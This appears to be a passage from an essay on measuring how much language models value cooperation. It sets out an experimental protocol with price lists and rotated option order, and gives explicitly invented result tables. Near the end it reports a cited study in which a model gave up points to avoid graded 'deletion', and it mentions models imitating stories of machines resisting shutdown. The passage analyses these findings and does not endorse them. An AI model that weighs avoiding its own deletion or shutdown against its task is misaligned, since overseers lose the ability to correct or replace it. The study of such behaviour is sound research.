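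5. **Vary the gain.** The partner gains £6, £3 or a penny, or there is no partner. The model always has the same 50 per cent chance of receiving £6 itself. The prompt describes the partner as a person, since a copy of the model might be bound to make the same choice.
6. **Repeat.** With 25 calls for each of the four arrangements of names and order, there are 100 answers at each price, and a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points. The switching price is the cost at which the model cooperates in half of the calls.
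7. **Change the goal and the wording.** The experimenter runs everything again with an instruction to maximise the model's own earnings, and again with one to maximise both players' combined earnings. Several rewordings of the whole prompt show how far the prices depend on phrasing.

The instruction about combined earnings works like Späth's object of known value, because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. The model should cooperate at costs up to £6 when its partner gains £6, up to £3 when the gain is £3, and up to £0 when nobody gains. If it can't do this when told to, its prices under the open goal are weak evidence of how much it values cooperating.

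Testing every combination of twelve costs and four gains, with 100 calls for each, takes 4,800 calls per goal, or 14,400 for all three goals with one wording. This is affordable. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on calls to all 20 models.

### What five models would answer

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. The first table gives the percentage of calls in which each model cooperates under the open goal when its partner gains £6.

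| Invented model | −£1 | £0 | £1 | £2 | £3 | £4 | £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values cooperating | 100 | 100 | 98 | 88 | 50 | 12 | 0 |
| Indifferent to cooperating | 88 | 50 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default player | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reacts to social wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Takes the first option | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

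The model in the last row ignores the money and always picks the option listed first. Rotating the order brings its average cooperation rate to 50 per cent at every price. Without rotation, it would look like a default cooperator or a default defector, depending on which option the experimenter listed first.

The second table gives the switching prices.

| Invented model | No partner | Partner gains 1p | Partner gains £3 | Partner gains £6 | Partner gains £6, told to maximise combined earnings |
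|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values cooperating | £0 | £0 | £1.50 | £3 | £6 |
| Indifferent to cooperating | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £6 |
| Default player | Over £10 | Over £10 | Over £10 | Over £10 | Over £10 |
| Reacts to social wording | £0 | Over £10 | Over £10 | Over £10 | Over £10 |
| Takes the first option | None | None | None | None | None |

The valuer's V is £3, and its price rises by 50p for each extra pound its partner gains. The indifferent model's V is zero. Its last column shows that it can take the partner's gain into account when told to, so its zeros do not come from bad arithmetic.

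The default player and the model that reacts to social wording give identical answers in the first table, but the solo version and the penny column distinguish them, as with the human players.

Some real models may fall between these rows. Claude Haiku and Gemini kept paying into a pool when nothing was at risk, then almost stopped once the prompt made their own cash the goal. A model like that could cooperate at every price under the open goal and still show £6 in the last column, because the instruction there replaces its default.

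### Would an imitator pass?

A model trained on the writings of people who would give up £3 for a stranger, but not £4, might give exactly the same answers as the valuer. Its value for cooperating would still be genuine in the behavioural sense, which depends on how the model chooses, whatever the source of its choices. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched the target. The model really did choose more or less cautiously, even though its caution came from training. Likewise, we would still count the £3 Ann gives up even if she learned her generosity by copying her parents.

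Imitation matters more if we want to predict what a model will do in other settings. A model that has absorbed the results of economics experiments might give up as much as people do to cooperate in anything that resembles one, but behave differently when negotiating a contract. The experimenter can test this by making cooperation require tedious work, or by placing the choice in the middle of a longer task. If the model values cooperating, it should still give up more when others gain more. Zhou and Ackerman's results give us reason not to assume that it will.

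Mikaelson and colleagues tried to make imitation harder by using consequences specific to AI systems instead of the pain and pleasure used in an earlier experiment. This helps only a little, because a model can also imitate the many stories about machines that don't want to be switched off. They also treat coherent choices as a sign of real preferences. But a model that imitates a consistent person will be consistent, and people with real preferences sometimes choose inconsistently, for example by switching twice on a price list.

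The objection succeeds if "genuine" refers to how the model works inside. No list of choices can distinguish a model that weighs Ben's gain from one that reproduces the answers of people who do. Telling them apart would take evidence about how the model produces its choices, the kind Mazeika and colleagues began to collect.

### Principle or lack of concern?

A model that cooperates at every price may be following a principle, like the woman who would give up £50 rather than defect. A measure of the value of cooperating should not make a model look more like a default player when it cares more about cooperating.

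A principle has a purpose, so the experimenter can look for cases where it no longer applies. The solo version is one such case, as it was for her. Another is a choice that would take £6 from Ben instead of giving him £6, which a model that wants to help others has a reason to refuse. A default player would keep choosing the same option in both cases. The test has to fit the principle, though. A model that keeps its promises should respond to whether it made one, and perhaps not at all to how much Ben gains. The protocol above would misclassify this model unless the experimenter also varied whether it had made a promise.

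No version distinguishes a default player from a model whose principle is to choose whichever option looks cooperative, but in the behavioural sense the two do not differ.

Even when the experimenter can identify a principle, the list shows only that its value is over £10. The experimenter can easily write £10,000 in a prompt, but unless they will pay that much, they learn only what the model says it would do.

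A sharp switch doesn't prove that a model is following a rule, either. Claude Opus 4.1 took the extra point when deletion was graded 0 and never took it at grade 1 or above. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this as a specialised safety mechanism rather than a trade-off. But the model gave up only one point each time, and a model that weighed deletion against points would do the same if it gave avoiding grade 1 deletion more weight than one point. Offering it 30 points, and then 3,000, would help show whether it follows a rule or gives avoiding deletion a large but limited weight.
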